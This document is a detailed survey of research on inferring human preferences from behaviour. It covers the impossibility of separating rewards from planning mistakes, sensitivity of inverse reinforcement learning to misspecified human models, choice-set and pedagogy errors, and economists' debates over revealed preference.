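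Two accounts of a person's preferences may agree on every prediction, but a machine that maximises one will act differently from a machine that maximises the other. This sort of ambiguity is harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Anyone could launch a satellite with the angel theory just as well. For preferences, a commenter gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. One model treats the coffee as a mistake, because the person would rather not need it. Another treats avoiding heroin as the mistake, because the person would seek out more after trying it. Most people would reject the second model at once, but not because of its predictions.

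### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano (2015) had reached a similar view informally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task was to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He called this problem "easy" because his assumptions removed every practical obstacle, but he thought it was still wide open.

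Christiano argues that if the inferred reward is only meant to help a machine match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a perfectly accurate model leads only to perfect mimicry. To do better than the expert, the machine has to discard some of the expert's behaviour, and only the model of mistakes can identify which parts. "The error model isn't an afterthought", Christiano writes. Accuracy doesn't help here, because a model can predict every action without distinguishing the mistakes. Asking what the brain is "really" optimising doesn't help much either, because the most principled answer is probably reproductive success, which isn't what people hoping to learn human values are looking for.

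He thought IRL could still be useful in narrow tasks such as driving from A to B, where people are close enough to rational for a simple error model to work. He doubted that this would extend to designing a city or running a company. A commenter suggested that where a preference is unclear, a machine could protect the person's ability to choose. That might be sensible, but the machine would still be acting without knowing the preference.

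### How people agree about each other's mistakes

The theorem applies to people as well as machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they are making, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* proposes that people attribute preferences to others by instinct. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat things as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict them. According to the post, we attribute preferences to work out what would satisfy the person instead. That would explain why the best predictive model need not be the one people find reasonable.

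The instincts people share may also be wrong, and they don't always lead people to agree. In Evans and his co-authors' experiment, for example, the judges split almost evenly over whether the donut-eater preferred the café.

People can also ask about preferences, but an answer is behaviour too. When a smoker says "I wish I could stop", a planner that ignores rewards could have produced both the sentence and the smoking. Treating the sentence as evidence that the smoking is a mistake means assuming that the smoker knows their own mind and isn't just being polite to a doctor. This assumption is reasonable but can be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change people's reports of their own values.

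Another possibility is to examine how the decision was made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he will win. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could show whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, and whether it called when the chance of winning was above or below one half. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

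### Gaze, response times and deliberate failures

Two studies from 2026 ask what more evidence could achieve for particular biases. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study someone who learns by trial and error which of several options is best, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 20% of the time and another 60%, but the diner remembers half of all bad meals as good. The restaurants then seem to be good 60% and 80% of the time. A diner with a perfect memory, in a town where those are the true figures, would make the same choices with the same probabilities for ever. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on choices alone can tell the two diners apart better than a coin toss. (An observer who knew how good the restaurants were could do it.)

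They get a different result for confirmation bias, where people explain away more failures the surer they already are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could rely on a learner's early mistakes fading, but confirmation bias may leave someone stuck with a worse option permanently. An observer who can interfere may still be able to detect the bias by making the person's chosen option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a biased person who was confident enough at the start stays with it. With enough failures, the observer can tell the two apart as reliably as required.

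The same test can't distinguish an unbiased person from someone who sees every failure correctly but overlooks some successes, because a run of failures looks the same to both. The observer must also know beforehand which two models to compare and deliberately give people bad outcomes. It is still unknown whether watching people patiently, without intervening, could ever reveal confirmation bias.

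Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models choices between pairs of options, such as two chatbot answers. The log-odds of choosing one option over the other are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in their value on careful reflection, β is the attention paid to that difference, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking whatever comes first. Suppose someone picks A over B 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 0.4. With no default (η = 0), A may be slightly better (Δ = 0.4, β = 1) or much better in a way that is hard to notice (Δ = 4, β = 0.1). A may also be worse but benefit from a default (Δ = −0.6, β = 1, η = 1). Xing proves that without further restrictions, no prior, model or amount of choice data can separate the three quantities.

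Measurements other than choices can help narrow down which preferences and mistakes explain a person's behavior. In a dataset of perceptual judgements, Xing found that response times contained information about the size of the gap between options that single choices didn't, and that where people looked acted like a default. Inferring preferences from this evidence still requires an assumption about how the two are related, such as that people hesitate longer when two options are close in value.

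### Training a network to plan as a person does

Shah and colleagues knew about the impossibility result and tried to find out how little they needed to assume. They represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate the backward calculation of value. The network takes in a map and a reward and outputs a policy. The researchers could use gradient descent to adjust the network's weights and learn how someone plans, or to adjust the reward while holding the weights fixed and learn what someone wants.

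They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That still doesn't exclude the mirror image, so they tried two further assumptions as alternatives:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learned to plan from 7,000 policies with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. The tennis study relied on the same kind of knowledge.
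- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learned to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies. Starting from there, the researchers adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the person.

The "people" were simulated planners on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One planner was optimal, and two were impatient, one unaware of its future temptation and one that anticipated it. Another was short-sighted, one overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended, and one underestimated it. Each also had a noisy version that followed the softmax rule, making twelve in all. The researchers scored an inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan obtained. They also tested how well each method predicted the person's actions on new grids with the same rewards but different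 walls.

| Method | True reward earned, average of all 12 | True reward earned, optimal person | Actions predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to follow softmax | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Both learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Both learned, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
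| Exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning how people plan worked better than assuming a model of it. The gain was largest for simulated people who were noisy and impatient. For the naive ones among them, learning from known rewards earned 98.5% of the possible reward, compared with 77.3% when the network assumed softmax choices. Learning from known rewards did not always do better than assuming people were close to optimal, perhaps because most of the simulated people were.

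The last two rows show that a method can predict behavior well in new surroundings even when the reward it inferred is wrong, so good predictions may reveal little about preferences. Without the near-optimal start, joint learning best predicted what people would do on new grids, but its rewards were almost worthless. It earned the same 2.6% for all twelve people, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the person and that the learned planner accounted for nearly all of the behavior, much like the indifferent planner. For the optimal person, the exact calculation had the worst predictions and the best reward, though high accuracy is difficult on these grids because several moves are often equally good.

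Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed and wrote that the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. That comparison was for the optimal person, where the exact calculation earned 98.1% and the network about 87%. When softmax noise was added to that person's choices, the exact calculation earned only 8.7%, while the planner learned from known rewards earned 91.4%. The network's disadvantage therefore disappears when the exact calculation assumes the wrong kind of noise. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need to compromise between learning from data and building in known biases. They also warned that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption that all their methods share.

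### Skipping the planner

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid the weakness that Shah and colleagues identified, because their method doesn't learn a planner. They train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the true reward. On Shah and colleagues' grids, 5,000 pairs were enough for near-perfect scores with all twelve kinds of simulated person, and the method matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards every time.

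Preferences and mistakes can be learned together even when the demonstrations aren't attempts at the task. In a simulated test where a robot had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Robots trained with standard imitation methods, including GAIL and AIRL, ended no closer to the goal than they began. Demonstrators who consistently reached for the wrong place also caused little difficulty, as long as each wrong place corresponded to one right place.

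Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the inferred reward approaches the best estimate that the behaviour allows. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the training data include the true rewards, which can't be learned from observing behaviour alone. The proof also assumes that new behaviour, including its mistakes, comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

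In these experiments the simulator supplied the true rewards. The main robotics tests used 10,000 labelled situations for each of 1,280 tasks. For people, researchers would have to assign the rewards or estimate them some other way, and Schwarzer and colleagues list estimated rewards as an open problem. If a commuter plays a driving game for points, the analyst knows the reward during the game. But to use the game to interpret the commuter's drive to work, the analyst must assume that the commuter makes the same mistakes in both, and the game scores can't confirm that.

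## How far a slightly wrong model of the person misleads

People don't make exactly the same mistakes in a driving game as they do driving to work, and no planner, including the softmax rule, describes a person exactly. So it matters whether a nearly correct planner leads to a nearly correct reward. If so, better psychology will steadily improve the inferred rewards. Otherwise, a method could describe people's behaviour almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about what they want.

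Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are broadly optimistic about inferring rewards with a slightly wrong model of the person. Skalse and Abate reach almost the opposite conclusion in a series of papers. Both sides have theorems, which don't contradict each other.

### A tiny error in behaviour, a huge error in reward

Hong and colleagues describe a reward by its parameters θ, such as the weight on a minute of driving, which the analyst fits by maximum likelihood. To measure how wrong the planner is, they compare the person's policy π\* with the policy π̃ that the planner predicts for the same reward, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

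KL = Σ π\*(a | s) log(π\*(a | s) / π̃(a | s)), summing over all actions

The KL divergence between the person's actual policy and the one the planner predicts is zero when the two match. If a commuter takes the motorway on 80% of mornings and the planner predicts 73%, the divergence is about 0.013. If the planner predicts 50%, it is about 0.19.

Their first theorem applies to problems with continuous actions, such as choosing a speed, and holds for any assumed planner and any record of behaviour. However small a divergence we allow, there could be a person whose policy stays within it in every situation, but the squared distance between their true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest distance possible.

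Hong and colleagues prove with a constructed example that a slightly wrong model of the person can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. Suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest when the number equals θ. The record contains a single choice, very close to 1, so an analyst who assumes softmax choices infers that θ is near 1. But this person's θ could be almost 0, if people with such a low θ greatly overvalue numbers in a tiny window around the recorded one. If that window is narrow enough, they almost never choose a number in it, and their policy is almost the same as softmax. Yet any number inside the window is more likely than any number outside it, so the recorded choice is as typical of this person as a single choice can be.

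Hong and colleagues doubt that this occurs in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the recorded actions fall. The quirk also has to fit within a narrow range of continuous actions, and a choice between only two routes to work has no such range.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

The good news is a second theorem, which limits the average error in the inferred parameters θ̃:

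E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL]

The left side averages over the records the person might have produced. The right side averages only over the situations the person actually gets into, and only for their true reward θ\*, so the planner's errors about people with other rewards do not affect this average.

The theorem requires both policies to be "strongly log-concave" in θ, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. So once an action starts to become less likely as someone cares more about a thing, it can't become more likely again as they care even more.

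Ordinary behaviour can violate this assumption. Someone who hardly cares about coffee drinks instant at home, someone who cares a bit more goes to a café, and an enthusiast stays at home with an expensive machine. An analyst who only knows that a person stayed at home must choose between two very different values of θ, and a small error in the planner could change which one they choose. Hong and colleagues give a similar example on a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up is the best action if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

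The limit on the error also depends on c. If behaviour barely responds to the reward, c is close to zero and the limit is very large. One example is the far-sighted driver in Chan and colleagues' simulation, who merged in the same place whatever the weight on speed.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when the person has false beliefs about the dynamics. With k actions and rewards no larger than R, it is at most 2kR/(1 − γ)² times Δ, where Δ is the largest total error in the believed probabilities for any action. They derive a similar bound for a wrong discount factor. Both bounds are linear in the error, but the constants are huge. In the researchers' gridworlds, with five actions, rewards up to 3 and γ = 0.98, the constant for false beliefs is 75,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another makes Δ 0.02, so the bound allows a divergence of up to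 1,500. For comparison, predicting 50% when the true probability is 80% gives a divergence of only 0.19. The bound is too loose to be reassuring, so any evidence that small errors do little harm has to come from the experiments.

### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

The first experiments used three small grids. A simulated person could head for a goal worth θ = 3, past lava that would trap them, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, which made them keener on the goal, and others discounted the future too heavily, which made them keener on the waypoint. The analyst inferred θ by assuming a softmax planner with correct beliefs and the correct discount factor γ. In all three grids, the error in θ was small when the person's policy diverged only slightly from the assumed planner's, and it grew less than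 proportionally as the divergence increased.

The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Here θ was the horizontal position of the pad, so the analyst was inferring where the pilot wanted to land. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed, and others were still learning to fly. The results had the same pattern.

For the last test, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to account properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers pooled the flights, trained a single policy on them by behavioural cloning, and treated this clone as the true human policy. They then gave the analyst a series of planners, each of which acted like the clone with some probability and like a near-perfect pilot the rest of the time. The error in the inferred landing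 site fell as the planners acted like the clone more often, with no sign that a small modelling error made it very large.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Each improved planner was better because it contained more of the right answer. A psychologist who adds one bias to a planner but leaves out another isn't guaranteed to get steadily closer to the truth. The reward was also a single number in every experiment.

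Hong and colleagues assume throughout that only one θ fits the behaviour best. They call this assumption "rather strong" but make it because they regard non-uniqueness as a separate problem. The assumption seems fair when θ is a landing site. But many different rewards generally fit a person's behaviour equally well, and a small error in the assumed planner can change which ones do.

### What each standard planner tolerates

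Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for that ambiguity. They imagine an analyst who sees the person's exact policy and finds a reward that reproduces it under the planner the analyst assumes. They then ask which other planners the person could have had without making the inferred reward wrong.

An inferred reward can be judged correct by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

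| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even without an error |
| Softmax, with later choices assumed perfect | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise scale only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong noise scale only |

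The middle row is favourable to softmax. Suppose someone takes the best of three routes on 60% of mornings and each of the others on 20%, even though one of these is much worse than the other. An analyst who mistakes this for softmax behaviour will still identify the best route, but will wrongly conclude that the other two are equally good. This tolerance doesn't extend to the commuter with false beliefs, who took the better route on only 6% of mornings.

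None of these planners is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the dynamics, even by the weaker standard. In 2023 Skalse and Abate added the caveat that the inferred ranking would "presumably" be similar to the true one if the assumed values were close to correct, and they checked this the following year.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure called STARC to calculate how far apart two rewards are. It removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, then scales the two rewards to the same length and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

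An assumed planner f is then "ε-robust" to a person's actual planner g, which must differ from f, if three conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(r₁) = g(r₂), the rewards r₁ and r₂ are at most ε apart. So the reward the analyst infers is always close to the true one.
2. Whenever f(r₁) = f(r₂), the two rewards are at most ε apart. This excludes planners that would be ambiguous even if they were correct and only give good answers by luck.
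3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so the analyst never sees behaviour that the assumed planner makes impossible.

By this definition, a planner that potential shaping leaves unchanged is not robust to even a tiny error in the discount factor γ, for any ε below 0.5. This applies to all three standard planners. Estimates of how fast people discount the future vary a good deal, so analysts will probably get γ at least slightly wrong.

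The student who chose between studying and resting shows how this happens. With γ = 0.9, studying was worth 1.7 more than resting. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.89, with resting and what follows it at 0, needs a reward for studying and a value G for the good situation such that:

r(study) + 0.89 × G = 1.7

One solution assigns −0.97 to studying and 3 to the situation, which is nearly right. Another assigns +179.7 to studying and −200 to the situation. It fits the behaviour equally well, but with the student's real discount factor the total is 179.7 − 180 = −0.3, so the inferred reward favours resting. Potential shaping moves reward between now and later at a rate set by γ. If γ is wrong, a little reward is lost or gained with every unit moved, and moving enough units can reverse the preference.

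The same goes for wrong beliefs about the dynamics. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid where a person who tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives +1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for going straight right and +2 for either diagonal. Both average +1, so the person's behaviour there can't distinguish them. But if moves always go as intended, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

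A third theorem covers small errors of every kind. If a planner is continuous, as softmax and maximum entropy are, arbitrarily small changes in the policy can correspond to nearly opposite rewards. For example, someone who slightly prefers the motorway, by 0.01 with σ = 1, takes it on 50.25% of mornings, while someone with the opposite preference takes it on 49.75%. Skalse and Abate accept that this case isn't very worrying on its own. They consider excluding rewards that are close to zero, but this doesn't help because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, with only a small part that determines what the person prefers.

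### Why the two verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Suppose a reward depends only on driving time. Hong and colleagues measure error by squared distance, which puts weights of −1 and −10 per minute far apart, at 81. Under STARC the two are identical, because both rank the routes the same way. Weights of −0.1 and +0.1 have a squared distance of only 0.04 but are opposites under STARC. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance for this reason, and Hong and colleagues list better measures of reward similarity as future work.

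For someone who wants to know what a person prefers, the ranking is surely closer to the point. But STARC has an oddity of its own, since it measures losses as a share of the range from the best policy to the worst. Getting a nearly indifferent commuter's preference backwards counts as a total failure, though it costs the commuter only 0.01 a morning. (If the commuter's choices are near even because they are careless rather than indifferent, the loss could be much bigger.)

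The larger difference is which rewards the analyst may consider. Hong and colleagues allow one parameter with one best value. Skalse and Abate's main results allow every possible reward, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a planner to fail. For example, a commuter might believe the motorway jams on 26% of mornings when it jams on 25%. If the reward can only be a multiple of driving time, the fitted weight is −0.9 instead of −1, and the belief would have to reach 35% before the weight dropped to zero. If a clear run and a jam can each have any reward, the same one-point error allows absurd answers.

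In the student's case, the rewards have to be absurd for a small error to reverse the preference. A discount error of 0.01 reverses a preference of 1.7 only if the good situation has a value below −170. If the analyst only considers values between −10 and 10, the inferred advantage of studying stays between 1.6 and 1.8. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, and that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is among those the analyst keeps.

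Hong and colleagues' optimism is reasonable for a reward with a few well-chosen features that each visibly affect what the person does, but it doesn't extend to a neural network that can assign any reward to any situation.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a result somewhere between the two. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst can choose the dynamics under which the person is observed. It measures error by how much true reward is lost when a machine pursues the inferred reward, which avoids the trouble with parameter distances. If the planner is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how far the person's behaviour falls short of optimal. This is much more reassuring when the person errs slightly than when their beliefs are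 badly wrong.

Stress tests of new methods don't always cover the errors that are dangerous in theory. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns rewards from several kinds of feedback, includes tests where the assumed noise scale for demonstrations is a hundred times too small. Its other tests alter noise levels or people's tendency to stop. None of the paper's tests alters the discount factor or the person's beliefs about the dynamics.

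### Options the person never had

An analyst can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one they notice. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

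The researchers simulated this kind of error on four 20 × 20 grids containing lava. Reaching the goal was worth 2, and the robot had to infer how much the person minded lava and each extra step. For each type of error, they drew 24 random pairs of lists. One list in each pair contained the paths the person could choose from, and the other contained the paths the robot assumed the person could choose from. The simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own list. Regret is the true reward lost when the robot uses the wrong list instead of the right one, so it is negative when the error helps.

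| Robot's list compared with the person's | Was the best path open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some paths missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some paths missing, others added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so the error usually made no difference to what the robot did. But in the last row, the average loss was about equal to the value of reaching the goal, and the largest loss was 24.7.

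These disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst one on the robot's list of their options. In one example, the person has two terrible paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list leaves out the other terrible path and includes several short, safe ones that the person couldn't take. The person therefore seems to have chosen a long path through lava over short, safe ones, and the robot infers that they like both lava and long paths.

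Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, since a long list is more likely to contain something worse than what the person chose. This is sensible as long as the person could have taken the best option. The peanut shopper effectively couldn't, and the extra item on the list caused the mistake. The main experiment also used random lists, so its averages don't measure how often real people's options produce each type of error.

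The researchers also simulated a more realistic case, in which a person takes the word "goal" to mean that every path must end there. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so this person didn't consider it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot assumed they had considered the better path and rejected it, and the regret was 0.666.

### Teaching mistaken for acting

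People who know that a machine is learning from them may behave differently from people who are simply doing a task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first group pedagogic and the second literal. In their example, a robot watches someone walk in order to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

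Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, the probability that grass is allowed falls to ½ × ½ / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3. If it assumes a teacher, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. Wrongly assuming a literal person therefore leaves the robot with a conclusion that is too weak but in the right direction, while wrongly assuming a teacher can make it certain of something false.

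Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. If the person and the robot both benefit from the robot's success, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. The person teaches, and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot assumes acting.
3. The person acts, and the robot assumes acting.
4. The person acts, and the robot assumes teaching.

The proof compares each combination with the next. The first is at least as good as the second, and the third at least as good as the fourth, because a robot does best when its assumption about the person is correct. The second is at least as good as the third because a teacher adapts their behaviour to a robot that assumes the person is acting rather than teaching, which by definition does no harm.

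The test used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed grids with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or made the player lose two points, giving eight possible rewards. In half the conditions people simply played. In the other half they knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. People who were teaching tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. As predicted, assuming that people were teaching when they were simply playing gave significantly worse guesses about the reward than assuming they were simply playing when they were teaching.

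Even with people who were teaching, a robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than one that didn't, though not significantly. The theory hadn't predicted this. The model of teaching was among the best in cognitive science, and its settings had been chosen to match these same demonstrations. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and found some evidence for this, but letting the robot estimate how much each person taught didn't improve its guesses about the reward. They point out that a model can get better at predicting people's actions without getting better at inferring their rewards.

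### Why accurate predictions say little about values

Steinhardt and Evans explained in a 2017 post how a slightly wrong model of a person can mislead. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly on 99% of the days. A model that has the goal right but is slightly off about how the task leads to it might get two days wrong and score 98%. Anyone who chooses between the two by accuracy will pick the one that is completely wrong about what the person wants.

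A model that infers the person likes the boring task would fail if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because it would predict that the person carries on with the task. But the record may contain no shortcuts, and may even leave out day 100, when the work pays off. A website's logs might show a student reading course notes every evening but leave out the exam and the job it led to.

Procrastination produces a similar pattern. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and cares about it, but leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed rational choice with softmax noise assigned a very high probability to finishing not being worth the effort to this person. It had also correctly predicted each day that they would put the work off. When they finally did it, the model's estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because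 the model could explain the whole record only as noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

A model with the right goal should arguably predict better in the end, because it can predict details that the other can't, such as which boring task the person does next. Steinhardt and Evans find this argument reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists have good grounds for thinking that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built around trees. Tree structure mattered only in unusual sentences, which hardly affected the score. They suggest judging a model by the few predictions that depend most on the person's goal, which here would include whether the person takes the short-cut.

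A model that correctly predicts what a person does under many conditions may still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the risks, or convinced that he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted but doesn't value it both predict his behaviour correctly with or without the treatment, and under many other conditions. People who know Bob would choose between the two theories based on their own experience of addiction.

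## Whether a correctly inferred motive is what the person wants

Even if the analyst has solved all these problems and the fitted reward describes exactly what motivates a person, that person may not want, on reflection, what they are motivated to get. A smoker who wishes to quit, for example, is still motivated to smoke.

Economists have argued about this for decades. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a man called Joe who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Suppose first that Joe takes the cake every day because he likes cake, as the reward fitted to his choices implies. Should an assistant that orders his lunch keep ordering the cake?

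### Preference as a pattern of choice

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could describe consumers without referring to anything in their minds. Someone who takes x when they could have had y reveals a preference for x over y. The theory requires only that they be consistent and not take y on another day when x is available. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this choice-based view behaviourism. The opposing view, mentalism, is that preferences are real states that explain behaviour, much as electrons explain what physicists observe.

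Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended Samuelson's approach in *The case for mindless economics* (2008). They argue that when economists talk about welfare they mean what people would choose, so neither brain scans nor reports of happiness can show that a choice was bad for the person. On this view Joe prefers cake, and there is no further question of whether he really wants it.

The approach can still represent a divided mind if the division affects what people choose. Gul and Pesendorfer's earlier model of temptation lets the value of a dessert depend on what else is on the menu:

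u(fruit | only fruit) > u(cake | cake and fruit) > u(fruit | cake and fruit)

With these values, Joe takes cake whenever he can but is better off where there is none, because resisting it is unpleasant. He would show this by walking to a café that serves only fruit.

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), reply that Joe might never go to that café and still be happier if it were the only one open. Going there would mean admitting that he can't resist cake, and he might dislike that more than the temptation. His choices would then match those of someone who isn't troubled by cake at all. They point out that any behaviour is compatible with any claim about which surroundings make a person better off. For example, we know by common sense that someone who always picks cake over a painful death wouldn't be happiest with death as the only option, but we can't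 infer this from their choices alone.

### Belief, commitment and the last slice

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Joe is allergic to nuts and chooses cake over fruit, wrongly thinking the cake has no nuts, his choice doesn't show that he prefers cake with nuts to fruit.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts the point about beliefs but argues that it only requires the theorist to mention mental states when describing the options. Joe chose "a cake he believed to be free of nuts", and his preference for that option can still be just a pattern in his choices. This preserves the definition, but an analyst who has only the cafeteria's till records can't tell what Joe believed about the cake he bought.

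Another objection to defining preferences as patterns of choice is that a pattern can't explain the choices it consists of. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that we can explain choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern, without identifying their cause. An explanation of this kind may be all an economist needs to forecast the demand for cake, but it doesn't help determine whether Joe would endorse his choice.

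Amartya Sen argues in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people sometimes choose what they expect to be worse for them. Suppose Joe leaves the last slice of cake for a colleague. A record of his choice would be the same whether he acted from what Sen calls sympathy or from what Sen calls commitment. Joe acts from sympathy if her pleasure makes up for the cake, and from commitment if he expects to be worse off but leaves the slice because he thinks he should.

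Sen later added that people can break the consistency rule out of good manners. Joe might take cake when two slices are left but fruit when only one is, because it's rude to take the last slice. An analyst who sees only the days with one slice left will infer that he prefers fruit. An assistant that relies on this inference will bring fruit to his desk, where he would prefer cake because nobody else is waiting for it.

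Hausman defines a preference as a person's ranking of the options after considering everything they think relevant, which can include duty and manners. On this definition, Joe does prefer to leave the last slice, but satisfying his preferences needn't make him better off. Hausman treats preferences as good evidence of welfare only when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted.

What a person prefers after reflection is not the same as their welfare, and Joe might stand by his sacrifice however long he thought about it. A motive such as duty, unlike most cravings, may already be the result of reflection.

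### When the display decides

Now suppose Joe takes whichever dessert the staff put at the front of the counter. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made this case famous, conclude that the manager can't just give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because their choice depends on where the manager puts the cake.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard and accept that it will sometimes give no answer. They separate the set of options from "ancillary conditions", such as the display, which may affect what people choose but which a planner treats as irrelevant to welfare. Option x is better than option y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions. If Joe never takes the stale sandwich when there is cake or fruit, both desserts rank above the sandwich. Neither dessert ranks above the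 other, because he sometimes chooses each when both are available, so a planner who respects his choices could give him either.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking has no cycles, and that any ranking that settles more comparisons must sometimes contradict the person's choices.

An experiment shows how many comparisons the ranking can leave undecided. Students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. If one person had both valuations, the mug would rank above $3 and below $8 in P\*, but would be unranked against $5.

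To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out choices in which the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, though they don't want to be hit by a car. Evidence that a choice is suspect has to come from something other than the choice itself, such as a test of what the person knew or a brain scan, and the choice counts as a mistake only if the person's sound choices contradict it. The analyst can discard Joe's choice on a day when a pillar hid the fruit from him, but has no such reason to discard it if Joe saw both desserts.

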